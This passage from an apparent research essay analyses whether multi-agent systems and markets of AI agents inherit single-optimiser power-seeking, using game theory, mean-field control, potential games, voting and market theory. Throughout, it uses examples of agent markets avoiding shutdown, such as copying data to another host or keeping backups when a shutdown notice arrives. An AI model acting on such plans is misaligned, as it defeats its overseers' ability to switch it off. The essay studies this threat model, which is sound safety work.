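In the proof, the environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the pair loses a point if the tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. A single agent that saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit together. The separated agents don't know in advance which squares they will be shown, so they can be sure to avoid the penalty only if they have already agreed on a tiling of the entire grid that obeys every rule. The length of the problem's description grows only with the number of digits in the grid's width, so a short description can require an enormous tiling.

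Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a decentralised problem is not simply a single-agent problem "in disguise". This is compatible with the coordinator, which turns a decentralised problem into an exactly equivalent single-agent one, because the new problem is so large. The equivalence may therefore be of little use for computing the answer. For example, an agent with two actions and ten bits of private memory can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states, so the coordinator has 2¹⁰²⁴ prescriptions to choose from for that agent alone, a number with 309 digits.

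These are worst cases, and staying on may be easy. For example, the joint plan "when a shutdown notice arrives, copy your data to another host" takes hardly any search to find. But once a team relies on shortcuts, we can't infer its tendency from that of an optimal coordinator. We have to check whether the shortcuts themselves respond to permuted rewards, as Turner and Tadepalli did for learning algorithms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A method that tries simple joint plans first would favour whichever outcome needs the least coordination. That could be "off" or "on", as the two kinds of market above illustrate.

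### Very large teams

Adding agents normally makes planning harder. An exception is when the agents are interchangeable and each responds only to the overall distribution of the others, because a planner can then track the share of the population in each state instead of tracking individuals. This mean-field approach is called mean-field control when the agents cooperate and a mean-field game when they compete. According to *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* (2022), multi-agent control is intractable in general, and the mean-field case is one of the special cases that are not.

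Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, study N identical agents under a central controller that maximises their average reward. The controller observes the distribution of the population and assigns a rule that maps each agent's own state to an action. This is the same idea as a prescription, except that everyone gets the same one. They prove that for any policy they allow, the average value in the N-agent system differs from the value in an infinitely large population by at most

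C/√N,

where C doesn't depend on N. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore cuts the maximum error to a tenth. The controller can plan for the infinite population, which takes an effort that doesn't grow with N, and the resulting policy will be nearly optimal for the real one if N is large.

The theorem assumes a controller from the start, so it doesn't show that separate agents behave like one. It adds to the transfer argument by showing that planning may be manageable in a large team of near-identical agents, which gives the team a better chance of finding a near-optimal joint strategy.

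Its assumptions also fit badly with the shutdown results. Let L_P measure how strongly an agent's transition probabilities depend on the rest of the population, and let L_Π measure how strongly the policy responds to the population. The theorem requires

γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1.

If both constants are 0.1, the discount rate γ must be below about 0.76, so a reward ten steps away counts for at most about 6% of an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, L_P must be below about 0.005 even if the policy ignores the population completely. The shutdown theorem is about agents with γ close to 1, and Gu and colleagues cover such agents only if they hardly affect one another.

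The bound also applies to value, which doesn't determine whether a group stays on, as an earlier section showed. Gu and colleagues' proof does include a bound on how far the distribution of the N agents can drift from that of the infinite population when both follow the *same* policy. This bound shrinks as N grows but rises over time, because each step can multiply the existing gap by (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) and adds a new error. With both constants at 0.1, this factor is 1.32, so a gap could grow about 258-fold over 20 steps. *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) gives similar one-step bounds for populations in which some agents influence each other more than others.

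These bounds are useful if we already know the policy. If 90% of agents in the mean-field model copy their data after a shutdown notice, about 90% of a large real population following the same policy should do so. But we can't infer from the bounds whether the best policy for N agents resembles the best policy for the infinite population. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found good approximations to optimal strategies as well as values, in settings without learning. We would need such a result for every permutation of the rewards to show that the power-seeking tendency carries over from the infinite population to N agents.

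Real markets also have specialists. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (Mondal, 2021) allows K classes of agents, with identical agents within each class. In one case, the approximation error grows with the sum of 1/√N_k over the classes, where class k has N_k agents. For 10,000 agents of one kind, this sum is 0.01. For 100 kinds with 100 agents each, it is 10, which is too large to be informative for most purposes. A class with one member adds 1 to the sum, however large the rest of the market is.

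Averaging over many agents cancels only independent errors. A shutdown notice reaches everyone at once, and copies of one model may all misread it in the same way. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shocks common to all agents remain in the limit, so the population's path is itself random. The 1/√N error is then relative to the expected outcome given those shocks. A mean-field model of the market could handle this only if it explicitly included the shutdown notice.

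The approach also cannot handle cases where the outcome depends on a single agent. Suppose the market survives if at least one of its million agents has kept a backup. The model tracks only the share of agents with a backup, so a rise in that share from zero to one in a million would have to switch the outcome from "off" to "on". L_P would then have to be about a million, and it would have to be larger still for a larger population. The theorem's condition would fail for any realistic discount rate, although having at least one such backup may be the most likely way for the market to survive.

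## Agents with separate payoffs that jointly climb one function

Unlike the members of a team, the members of some groups have separate payoffs and want different things, but any member that raises its own payoff also raises one function common to the whole group. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined these groups in 1996 and called them potential games. Apart from teams, they are probably the best case for the transfer argument, because their members can act like a single optimiser without meaning to cooperate.

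### A function that nobody has to want

A game is a potential game if there is a function F of everyone's actions, called the potential function, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches action.

Suppose two rival agents in the market each choose whether to run or stop. If both stop, the company pays each 3 in compensation. An agent that runs alone takes all the customers and earns 4, while the other gets nothing. If both run, they compete and earn 1 each.

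| Joint action | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total payoff | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the first runs | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the second runs | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Both run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If both have stopped and the first agent starts running, its payoff rises from 3 to 4 and F rises from 0 to 1. If the second then starts, its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and F rises from 1 to 2. Whenever an agent improves its own payoff, F rises by the same amount. F can't rise for ever, because there are only finitely many joint actions. Agents that take turns to improve therefore eventually reach a point where neither can raise F by switching alone. This point is a Nash equilibrium, and here it is "both run".

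Neither agent has F as its goal, and F ranks the four joint actions in the reverse order of their total payoff. The market stays on although both agents would be better off if both stopped, so the company can't predict what this market will do from what would be good for its members.

Each agent's payoff is the sum of F and a part that depends only on the other agent's choice. The first agent's payoff is F + 3 if the second stops and F − 1 if the second runs. The first agent can't influence whether it gets the 3 or the −1, so it considers only F when choosing. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) proves a version for any number of players. It splits a game into component games according to whose choices affect the payoffs, and shows that the original game has a potential exactly when, in each component, the players whose choices affect the payoffs all have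 identical payoffs.

The two hosts in the section on error tolerance are another example. The average time there was 1 − x + x² hours, where x is the share of jobs on the second host, but the self-interested agents jointly minimise 1 − x + x²/2, which is lowest when x is 1. This is why no jobs go to the first host.

Most games have no potential function. To test for one, we can follow a loop in which one agent switches at a time and add up the gains of the agents that switch. If a potential F exists, it returns to its starting value at the end of the loop, so the gains must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that a potential exists exactly when the gains sum to zero around every loop. In the table, the gains around the loop are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero.

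### Getting stuck, and getting unstuck by chance

Under best-response dynamics, agents take turns, and each switches to the action that is best for it given what the others are doing. The group stops once no agent can do better by switching alone, which may happen at a local maximum of F that is not the global one. A team's shared reward is itself a potential function, so the pair from the first section that keeps going right is stuck at a local maximum. The global maximum is where both go left.

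Taking turns also matters. If one agent is going left and the other right, and both respond at the same moment, they swap sides, still fail to meet, and can keep doing this forever.

Logit response adds some randomness. An agent whose turn it is picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(u/t), where u is what the action would pay given the others' current actions and t is the amount of noise. In a potential game, the share of time the group spends at each joint action is then, in the long run, proportional to

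exp(F/t).

With t = 1, the pair spends 61% of its time with both going left, 22% with both going right, and the rest with one going each way. With t = 0.1, it spends over 99.99% of its time with both going left. As the noise t falls, the long-run distribution concentrates on the global maximum of F, where both go left.

A Boltzmann-rational agent with utility function F and temperature t follows this same formula, and Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem covers that decision procedure. So in the long run, a group of self-interested, slightly erratic agents makes the same choices as one noisy centralised optimiser. For a fixed set of payoffs, this is about as good a version of step 2 as one could hope for.

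However, the long run may take a very long time to arrive. If both agents are going right and t is 0.1, the agent whose turn it is has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going left. At t = 0.05, the chance is about 1 in 485 million. A company predicting what its market will do this month should probably pay more attention to where the market started than to the global maximum of F.

### Payoffs that nearly fit

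A real market would rarely pass the loop test exactly. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) ask how much of this behaviour survives when a game is only close to a potential game. They measure the distance between two games by the maximum pairwise difference, d, which is the largest discrepancy between what an agent would gain by switching alone in one game and what it would gain from the same switch in the other. If two games differ only by a fixed bonus to every agent, d is zero, because the bonus doesn't change what anyone gains by switching.

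Finding the nearest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, so computers can solve it reliably. For two agents with two actions each, we can do it by hand. There is only one loop, and the best we can do is spread its total evenly over the four steps, so d is a quarter of the total's absolute value. In one of Candogan and colleagues' examples, the total is 8 and the distance is 2.

Let h be the number of joint actions. They prove that under best-response dynamics, the group eventually enters, and never again leaves, the set of joint actions at which no agent can gain more than dh by switching. The proof uses loops again:

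1. If the group keeps returning to a joint action, then either no agent wants to leave it or it lies on a loop of improving switches.
2. In the nearby potential game, the gains around that loop add up to zero.
3. The loop has at most h steps, and the two games differ by at most d at each step. The real gains therefore add up to at most dh.
4. All the real gains are positive, so none of them can exceed dh either.

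Suppose d is 0.001 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For three agents with two actions each, h is 8 and no agent can gain more than 0.008. For ten such agents, h is 1,024 and the limit is 1.02, which has no effect because payoffs in this range already limit any gain to 1.

The factor h comes from the loops that agents might follow on the way to the global maximum of F, not from the maximum itself. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) uses the fact that at the optimum of an approximate potential function, no agent can gain more than the approximation error by switching strategy, however many agents there are. A group that found the global maximum of F would therefore be at a very good approximate equilibrium, but best-response dynamics may not find it.

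For logit response, Candogan and colleagues compare the group's long-run probability of each joint action with the probability that the nearby potential function gives, the one proportional to exp(F/t). The two differ by at most

(eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), where x = 2d(h − 1)/t.

This equals tanh(d(h − 1)/t), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. With d = 0.001 and t = 0.1 again:

| Agents with two actions each | Joint actions (h) | Largest possible difference |
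|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | almost exactly 1 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the result for ten agents is uninformative. To get 0.07 again with ten agents, we would need a d of about 0.000007.

Power-seeking concerns sets of outcomes, such as all the ways for the market to stay on. The published bound is for one joint action at a time, but its proof implies that the same tanh bound holds for a whole set. We therefore don't have to add up the errors over a few hundred joint actions, which would make even a good bound useless. In the proof, each joint action has a weight, and its long-run probability is that weight divided by the total. Replacing the potential game with the real one multiplies each weight by a factor between e⁻ˣ and eˣ, so the combined weight of any set also changes by a factor in that range. With five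 agents, the probability that the market is on is within 0.30 of the noisy optimiser's. With six, the bound exceeds one half, which is the largest error at which the power-seeking count still works, even for a noiseless optimiser.

More noise improves the bound, but only by weakening the optimisation. At t = 10, the bound for ten agents falls to 0.10, but if F ranges from 0 to 1, the best joint action is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the worst.

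As the noise falls towards zero, the tanh bound fails for any fixed d above zero, but the joint actions that keep a positive probability all have an F within 4d(h − 1) of the maximum. For three agents this margin is 0.028. If every joint action that turns the market off is further below the maximum than that, the market won't be off in the long run. For ten agents the margin is 4.1, which is too large to rule anything out.

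All these bounds are worst cases, and a real group could do far better. Suppose ten agents are indifferent between running and stopping in the potential game, and in the real game each gains 0.001 from running. At t = 0.1, each agent runs 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. The tanh bound doesn't distinguish this harmless game from a bad one, so a company with ten or more agents would have to study its own market's payoffs.

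### A market that settles only just

It is tempting to think that any group that settles down will still do so after a tiny change in its payoffs. Candogan and colleagues' first example shows otherwise. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays B** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 2 |

Agents that take turns switching to actions that raise their own payoffs always end up both playing B. If the 0.01 is changed to −0.01, the first agent gains 0.01 by switching to A when both are playing B. The second then gains 1 by switching to A, the first gains 1 by going back to B, and the second gains 2 by doing the same. This returns them to where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. If each is equally likely to move next, they spend a quarter of their time in each cell. No function can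 rise at every step of this loop, because it would have to return to its starting value.

The original game settled, but it was not close to a potential game. The gains around its loop total 3.99, so its distance from the nearest potential game is almost 1, and it settled only because of a margin of 0.01. This is consistent with the theorem, because with h = 4, dh is almost 4, which is more than any payoff in the table.

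A game close to a potential game can also cycle, but only among joint actions where no agent can gain more than dh by switching, so with few agents and a small d the cycling hardly matters. We can't tell which kind of game a market is by watching it settle, because the company would also need to know what its agents would gain from switches they never make.

### Better bounds for larger groups

These bounds depend on the number of joint actions because the agents respond only to what the others are doing now. Agents with a longer memory can have better guarantees. In fictitious play, each agent tracks how often the others have taken each action and responds to those frequencies. The relevant error for N agents is then Nd, which is 0.01 for ten agents with d = 0.001, compared with 1.02 for best response.

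*Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* (Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin, 2021) shows why. If some agent could still gain more than ε, its response in the next round adds at least ε to the total gain, and nobody else's response reduces it. Each of the N agents' gains differs from the change in F by at most d, so F must go up if ε is larger than Nd, apart from small errors that fade with time. The paper also proves that each agent only needs to exchange estimates with its current neighbours, provided that the network keeps passing information around. A large market plausibly works this way.

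But the guarantee is also weak, because it only ensures that F ends up at least about as high as at the *worst* approximate equilibrium. The pair that can go left or right has an equilibrium in which each goes left with probability 1/3, for an average reward of 2/3. Both going right earns 1, which satisfies the guarantee, even though a centralised optimiser would get 2.

Agents from different suppliers may also learn in different ways. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo left open what happens then, even in exact potential games. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question for mirror descent, a family of learning rules that shift gradually towards actions that have given high payoffs. Members of the group can use different versions of mirror descent and still approach an equilibrium, getting within ε of one in a number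 of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The paper extends the argument to near-potential games, where the group approaches an approximate equilibrium.

None of this work allows actions to change the state of the world, which any model of shutdown needs. Markov potential games do, by replacing actions with policies and payoffs with discounted sums over time. In a Markov α-potential game, when one agent changes its policy, the change in its own total differs from the change in a common function by at most α. Knowing only that a game meets this definition for some α tells us little. Etesami (2026) points out in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that if the cost at each step is between 0 and 1, every game meets it with α = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because the common function can be a constant. When γ is 0.99, this α is 100.

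Etesami proves that agents can approach equilibrium by learning separately, each seeing only the state of the world and its own actions and costs. If the potential function is itself a discounted sum over time, α is added to the final error without being multiplied by any other factor. This is a large improvement on dh. Etesami reports that Alatur and colleagues have also improved how results for exact Markov potential games depend on the number of players. But progress towards equilibrium is slow. When agents learn continuously, the learning error after T steps shrinks roughly as T to the power −2/15, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 30 million times as many steps.

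The transfer argument has two bigger problems. First, the theorem again guarantees only that the agents get near an equilibrium, which may be a poor local maximum. Second, it assumes that the agents can get from any state to any other, whatever policies they follow. It therefore doesn't apply to any market that someone could permanently shut down, because that market could never get from off back to on. Etesami applies the theorem to agents that choose machines for their jobs, where the assumption is more reasonable.

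### Rearranging everyone's payoffs

Even if a group maximises its potential function perfectly, the single-optimiser theorems apply to it only if permuting outcomes in the members' payoffs permutes the potential in the same way, as derived earlier.

The two rival agents fail this test. If we swap the payoffs for "both stop" and "both run", both agents get 1 if both stop and 3 if both run. The new game has a potential of 0 if both stop, 3 if one runs and 6 if both run, whereas a potential that had moved with the payoffs would be highest at "both stop". Running is better for each agent whatever the other does, both before and after the swap. The market therefore stays on in both games, so it is as unresponsive to this swap as the committee.

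This happens because part of each agent's payoff used to depend only on the other agent's action, so the agent could ignore it. The swap makes that part depend on the agent's own action too, so it starts to affect the agent's choice. In a team there is no such part, and every permutation of the shared reward permutes the potential in the same way. The same is true if the members' payoffs differ only by fixed amounts. For other groups, one has to check each permutation.

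There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of payoffs to the four joint actions. Only 8 of them give a potential game. In another 8 there is no exact potential but the agents still settle, and in the last 8 they cycle forever. Permuting the payoffs can therefore turn a game in which the agents jointly climb one function into a game in which they have no such function to climb.

Yet averaged over all 24 permutations, both agents are stopped exactly a quarter of the time, the same as for an optimiser choosing among four outcomes. Some permutations do rearrange the potential in the same way as the payoffs, namely those that only relabel an agent's own actions. Swapping "run" and "stop" for the first agent, the second, or both turns a game that ends with both stopped into one that ends at one of the other three joint actions. These three permutations are enough for the counting argument to give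 a ratio of 3 to 1.

This works only because the agents could value each joint action separately. The market described earlier does A if both agents choose A, does B if both choose B, and otherwise turns off, so many joint actions lead to "off". Agents that care only about outcomes must value all of those joint actions equally. Relabelling one agent's actions would give those joint actions different values, so such agents couldn't have the resulting payoffs. As in *Montezuma's Revenge*, being able to permute actions doesn't mean that we can permute outcomes.

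## Groups whose preferences do not add up to one objective

Most groups have neither a shared reward nor a potential function. They could still satisfy step 2 of the transfer argument if voting, bargaining or trade combined their members' preferences into one objective. Economists and voting theorists have found conditions under which this happens, but real groups rarely meet them.

### A majority that goes in circles

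Suppose three agents vote on whether the market should do A, do B or switch off.

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Off | A | B |
| Agent 2 | A | B | Off |
| Agent 3 | B | Off | A |

In a group of three agents, two prefer "off" to A, two prefer A to B, and two prefer B to "off". These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each agent's own preferences are consistent. A utility function for the group would have to value "off" above A, A above B, and B above "off", which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

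The agents could decide by voting between two options and then between the winner and the third. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to "off". If they start with "off" against A, "off" wins and then loses to B. In a cycle, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides whether the market stays on. Swapping "off" and A in all three rankings reverses the cycle, but the same last option still wins, so the group doesn't respond to the swap as an optimiser would.

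With only three agents and three options, the order in which the options enter has little effect. If the agents rank the options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. In the rest, one option beats the other two and wins whatever the order. "Off" therefore wins 37% of the time if it always enters last and 31% if it never does, compared with 33% for a single optimiser. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows.

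In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied voting rules that always turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how the members rank those two, then one member must be a dictator, meaning that the group prefers one option to another whenever that member does.

### Harsanyi's theorem

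Rankings leave out how strongly each member feels. Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using such comparisons. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a much more encouraging theorem by considering preferences over lotteries, which reveal how strong a preference is. It has three conditions:

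1. Each member ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
2. The group does so too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. This is the Pareto condition.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions,

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + b,

where the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the members' weights and b is a constant.

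The first two conditions rest on simpler principles. One is independence, which according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better.

Suppose one agent values A at 10, "off" at 6 and B at 0, while another values A at 0, "off" at 6 and B at 10. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each agent, so both prefer "off". A group that valued A and B at 10 and "off" at 9 would prefer the coin toss, which would break the Pareto condition. A group that adds the agents' values with a weight of 1 each values A at 10, "off" at 12 and B at 10, so it switches off.

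Harsanyi's theorem gives less support to step 2 than it seems to, because its second condition assumes that the group already has a utility function, and the theorem shows only what form that function must take. Groups can also fail the Pareto condition. The two rivals in the previous section each earn 1 by running, although each would earn 3 if both stopped, so their joint choice doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their payoffs in which both weights are positive.

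In a diverse group, the weighted sum may not restrict the group's preferences at all. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if the members' preferences differ enough, every possible set of preferences over the available options matches some combination of their utility functions. For example, if one agent cares only about "off", one only about A and one only about B, we can give the three outcomes any values by choosing the weights. No lottery is better than another for all three agents, so the Pareto condition does not constrain the group's preferences.

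The transfer argument also needs the weights to stay the same when we permute the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only one list of utility functions at a time. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves an analogue for many lists at once. Without a condition that links the lists, a group can satisfy all three of Harsanyi's conditions under every list and still lack the power-seeking tendency.

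Suppose two agents face three outcomes, "off", A and B. Each agent assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the two agents have different favourites. The group adopts the utility function of whichever agent values "off" more, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 for that agent and 0 for the other. If we permute both agents' utilities in the same way, "off" is one agent's favourite in four of the six arrangements, and the group switches off in all four. A single optimiser would switch off in two of the six.

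Small violations of the Pareto condition matter much less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) assumes that when every member finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Nascimento proves that the group's utility for every option is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The group's favourite option is therefore at most ε below the best option on that sum, so the violations can change the group's choice only between options that are nearly tied. But the proof assumes that the group has a utility function.

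### Members who disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's theorem, the group's members agree on how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights no longer work when members disagree about these probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

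If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always cuts the cake in half, each gets only 20. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the better plan. With equal weights, it always cuts the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

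Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another, must multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person had assigned to the evidence observed so far. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice had assigned a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red, while Bob had assigned 0.1. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 1.5.

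A market whose members disagree about next month's demand could behave in the same way. They might agree to shut it down after a busy month and keep it running after a quiet one, even though none of them cares how busy the month was.

We can still describe such a group as a single optimiser with an odd belief. In Critch and Russell's description, the robot believes that a hidden coin toss at the start decided whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is true, and it has the utility function of whoever is right. A red cake is then evidence that it is in Alice's world. If we apply the same permutation of outcomes to both utility functions and leave the beliefs and starting weights alone, the robot's objective changes in the same way, which is what an exact transfer requires.

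The counting argument also needs the available options to be symmetrical, and when two agents have different beliefs about the world, the options must be symmetrical under both sets of beliefs. Suppose one agent thinks the market could survive a shutdown by copying its data, and another thinks it couldn't. Swapping "off" with "on" might preserve the options under the first agent's beliefs, but not under the second's, where "off" is the only possible outcome.

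These results are about people who jointly own one machine, which is already a central decision-maker. Critch also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and do not want to revise their own. A market has no such machine, but betting can have a similar effect, since agents who bet on their predictions and win gain wealth and therefore influence.

### When does a crowd buy like one person?

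Economists often simplify an economy by treating all its buyers as one, whom they call a representative consumer. For this to work however wealth is distributed, moving money from one buyer to another must leave their total purchases unchanged. William Gorman showed in 1953 what this requires. At prices p, a buyer with wealth m must buy

a(p) + b(p) × m,

where a can differ from buyer to buyer but b must be the same for everyone. In other words, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way.

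Agents with different jobs are unlikely to do this. If a coding agent spends 80% of its money on computing and a search agent spends 20%, moving $100 from the coding agent to the search agent reduces their total spending on computing by $60.

A weaker condition is enough if each member's share of the total wealth never changes. Edmund Eisenberg showed in 1961 that the group then buys like a single consumer as long as getting richer doesn't change the proportions in which any member buys different goods. If the coding agent and the search agent each own half the wealth, they act like one consumer who spends 50% on computing, but if the coding agent owns 90%, they act like a different consumer who spends 74%.

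If agents change the proportions in which they buy goods as they get richer, their preferences may not add up to one objective even when each agent's wealth is fixed. Suppose a coding agent and a search agent each have a budget of 8. The coding agent buys four units of computing before spending anything on data, and the search agent buys four units of data before spending anything on computing.

| Prices | Coding agent buys | Search agent buys | Total |
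|---|---|---|---|
| Computing 2, data 1 | 4 computing, 0 data | 2 computing, 4 data | 6 computing, 4 data |
| Computing 1, data 2 | 4 computing, 2 data | 0 computing, 4 data | 4 computing, 6 data |

At the first set of prices, the pair bought the first total, though it could have bought the second for 14 and had 2 left over. At the second set of prices, it bought the second total, though it could have bought the first for 14. A single consumer who made these choices would be contradicting itself. But both agents are maximising sensible utility functions, and neither has gained or lost any money.

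Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that utility maximisation by each consumer places few restrictions on a group's total demand. Suppose an economy follows any continuous rule for how much of each good it wants to buy or sell at each set of prices. If only relative prices matter and the value of what it buys always equals the value of what it sells, then some group of utility-maximising consumers has total demand that follows that rule exactly, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

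So we learn almost nothing about a market's total demand from the fact that all its members are rational. The theorem doesn't show that real markets are this erratic, and buyers may be similar enough for their total demand to be orderly. But anyone who claims that a particular market's demand is orderly has to support the claim with facts about its buyers.

### The same trade, accepted and refused

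Wealth also affects which deals a market accepts. Some AI alignment researchers have used this to argue that a market of utility maximisers need not be a utility maximiser itself. Suppose Alice and Bob have peppers and mushrooms instead of cake. Alice's utility from having p peppers and m mushrooms is 2 log p + log m, and Bob's utility from the same amounts is log p + 2 log m. Alice therefore wants to maximise p²m, and Bob wants to maximise pm².

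Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them, and an outsider offers 60 peppers for 50 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, because the trade raises her utility, p²m, from 1,000,000 to 1,280,000. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses, because it lowers his utility, pm², from 1,000,000 to 400,000. The total stock is the same in both cases, so no utility function over that stock can explain both decisions.

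An outsider also can't always predict from prices what the market will do. Alice, with 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob, with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, are both content to trade at 3 peppers per mushroom. Alice would give up 10 mushrooms for 60 peppers, but Bob would refuse.

One reply is that an outcome should record who owns what, not just the total stock. "Alice gains 60 peppers" and "Bob gains 60 peppers" are then different outcomes, and a single optimiser could value them differently. Takashi Negishi made this idea precise in 1960, when he showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market equilibrium divides goods in a way that maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. For Alice and Bob, the weights are their shares of the total wealth.

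This makes step 2 work for a fixed set of weights, but permuting everyone's utilities can change the weights. Suppose Alice owns 100 peppers, Bob owns 100 mushrooms, and both now want to spend two-thirds of their wealth on peppers. A pepper then costs twice as much as a mushroom, so Alice has two-thirds of the wealth. If we swap peppers and mushrooms in both utility functions, a mushroom costs twice as much as a pepper and Alice's share falls to one-third. The swap exchanges the two goods but also halves the weight on Alice's interests, so the exact transfer fails.

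### Preferences with gaps in them

Nobody in a voluntary market has to accept a deal that makes them worse off, so the market resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a coding agent and a search agent must both agree to any change in what their market does. The market can do A, a slightly better version called A+, or B. From best to worst, the coding agent ranks these A+, A, B, and the search agent ranks them B, A+, A.

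Both agents agree to move from A to A+, but the coding agent vetoes any move to B, and the search agent vetoes any move away from B. The market therefore has no preference between B and either version of A. This differs from indifference, because a market that was indifferent between B and both versions of A would also be indifferent between A and A+, whereas this one prefers A+. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. They make the market's behaviour path-dependent, because it stays at B if it starts there and never reaches B otherwise.

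A familiar argument for treating capable systems as utility maximisers does not apply to the market. The argument is that anyone could exploit a system that wasn't one. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. The market accepts only changes that benefit at least one member and harm none, so no series of changes can return it to where it started with less money.

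*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's theorem to groups whose preferences do not add up to one objective. Such a group has a set of weighted sums of its members' utilities instead of a single sum. If everyone has a veto, the set includes every possible choice of weights, and the group prefers one outcome to another only if all of these sums agree.

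### Can a contract fill the gaps?

One of the researchers who had made this argument about markets later changed his mind, because a market with incomplete preferences misses gains that all its members would welcome. Suppose the market is equally likely to start at A or B. If it starts at A, someone will offer it B, and if it starts at B, someone will offer it A+. Its members veto both trades, so it ends up with A half the time and B half the time.

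Before they know where the market will start, the two agents could sign a contract to accept both offers. The market would then end up with B half the time and A+ half the time. B would be as likely as before, and A+ would replace A, which both agents like less. The contract would also complete the market's preferences, with A+ ranked above B and B above A.

If the market starts at A 80% of the time, the contract could keep the balance by requiring the market to accept B at random a quarter of the time and always accept A+. The market would still end up with B 20% of the time, but it would have A+ another 20% of the time and A only 60%.

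Such a contract can work without the members paying each other. Suppose a market will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. Each would veto the offer that costs them $1, but both gain on average by agreeing in advance to accept whichever comes. Supporters of this argument expect sufficiently capable agents to find such agreements and so merge into a single utility maximiser. They say that if real markets haven't done this, somebody could make a lot of money by selling the missing contracts.

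One critic objects that the argument assumes a particular short-sighted veto rule, which compares each offer only with what the group has now. The group could instead compare whole sequences of trades, rejecting any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and choosing freely among the rest. If the group is at A and knows that accepting B will bring an offer of A+, it won't stay at A, because ending up with A+ is better for both members. The group then avoids the loss without forming a preference between A and B.

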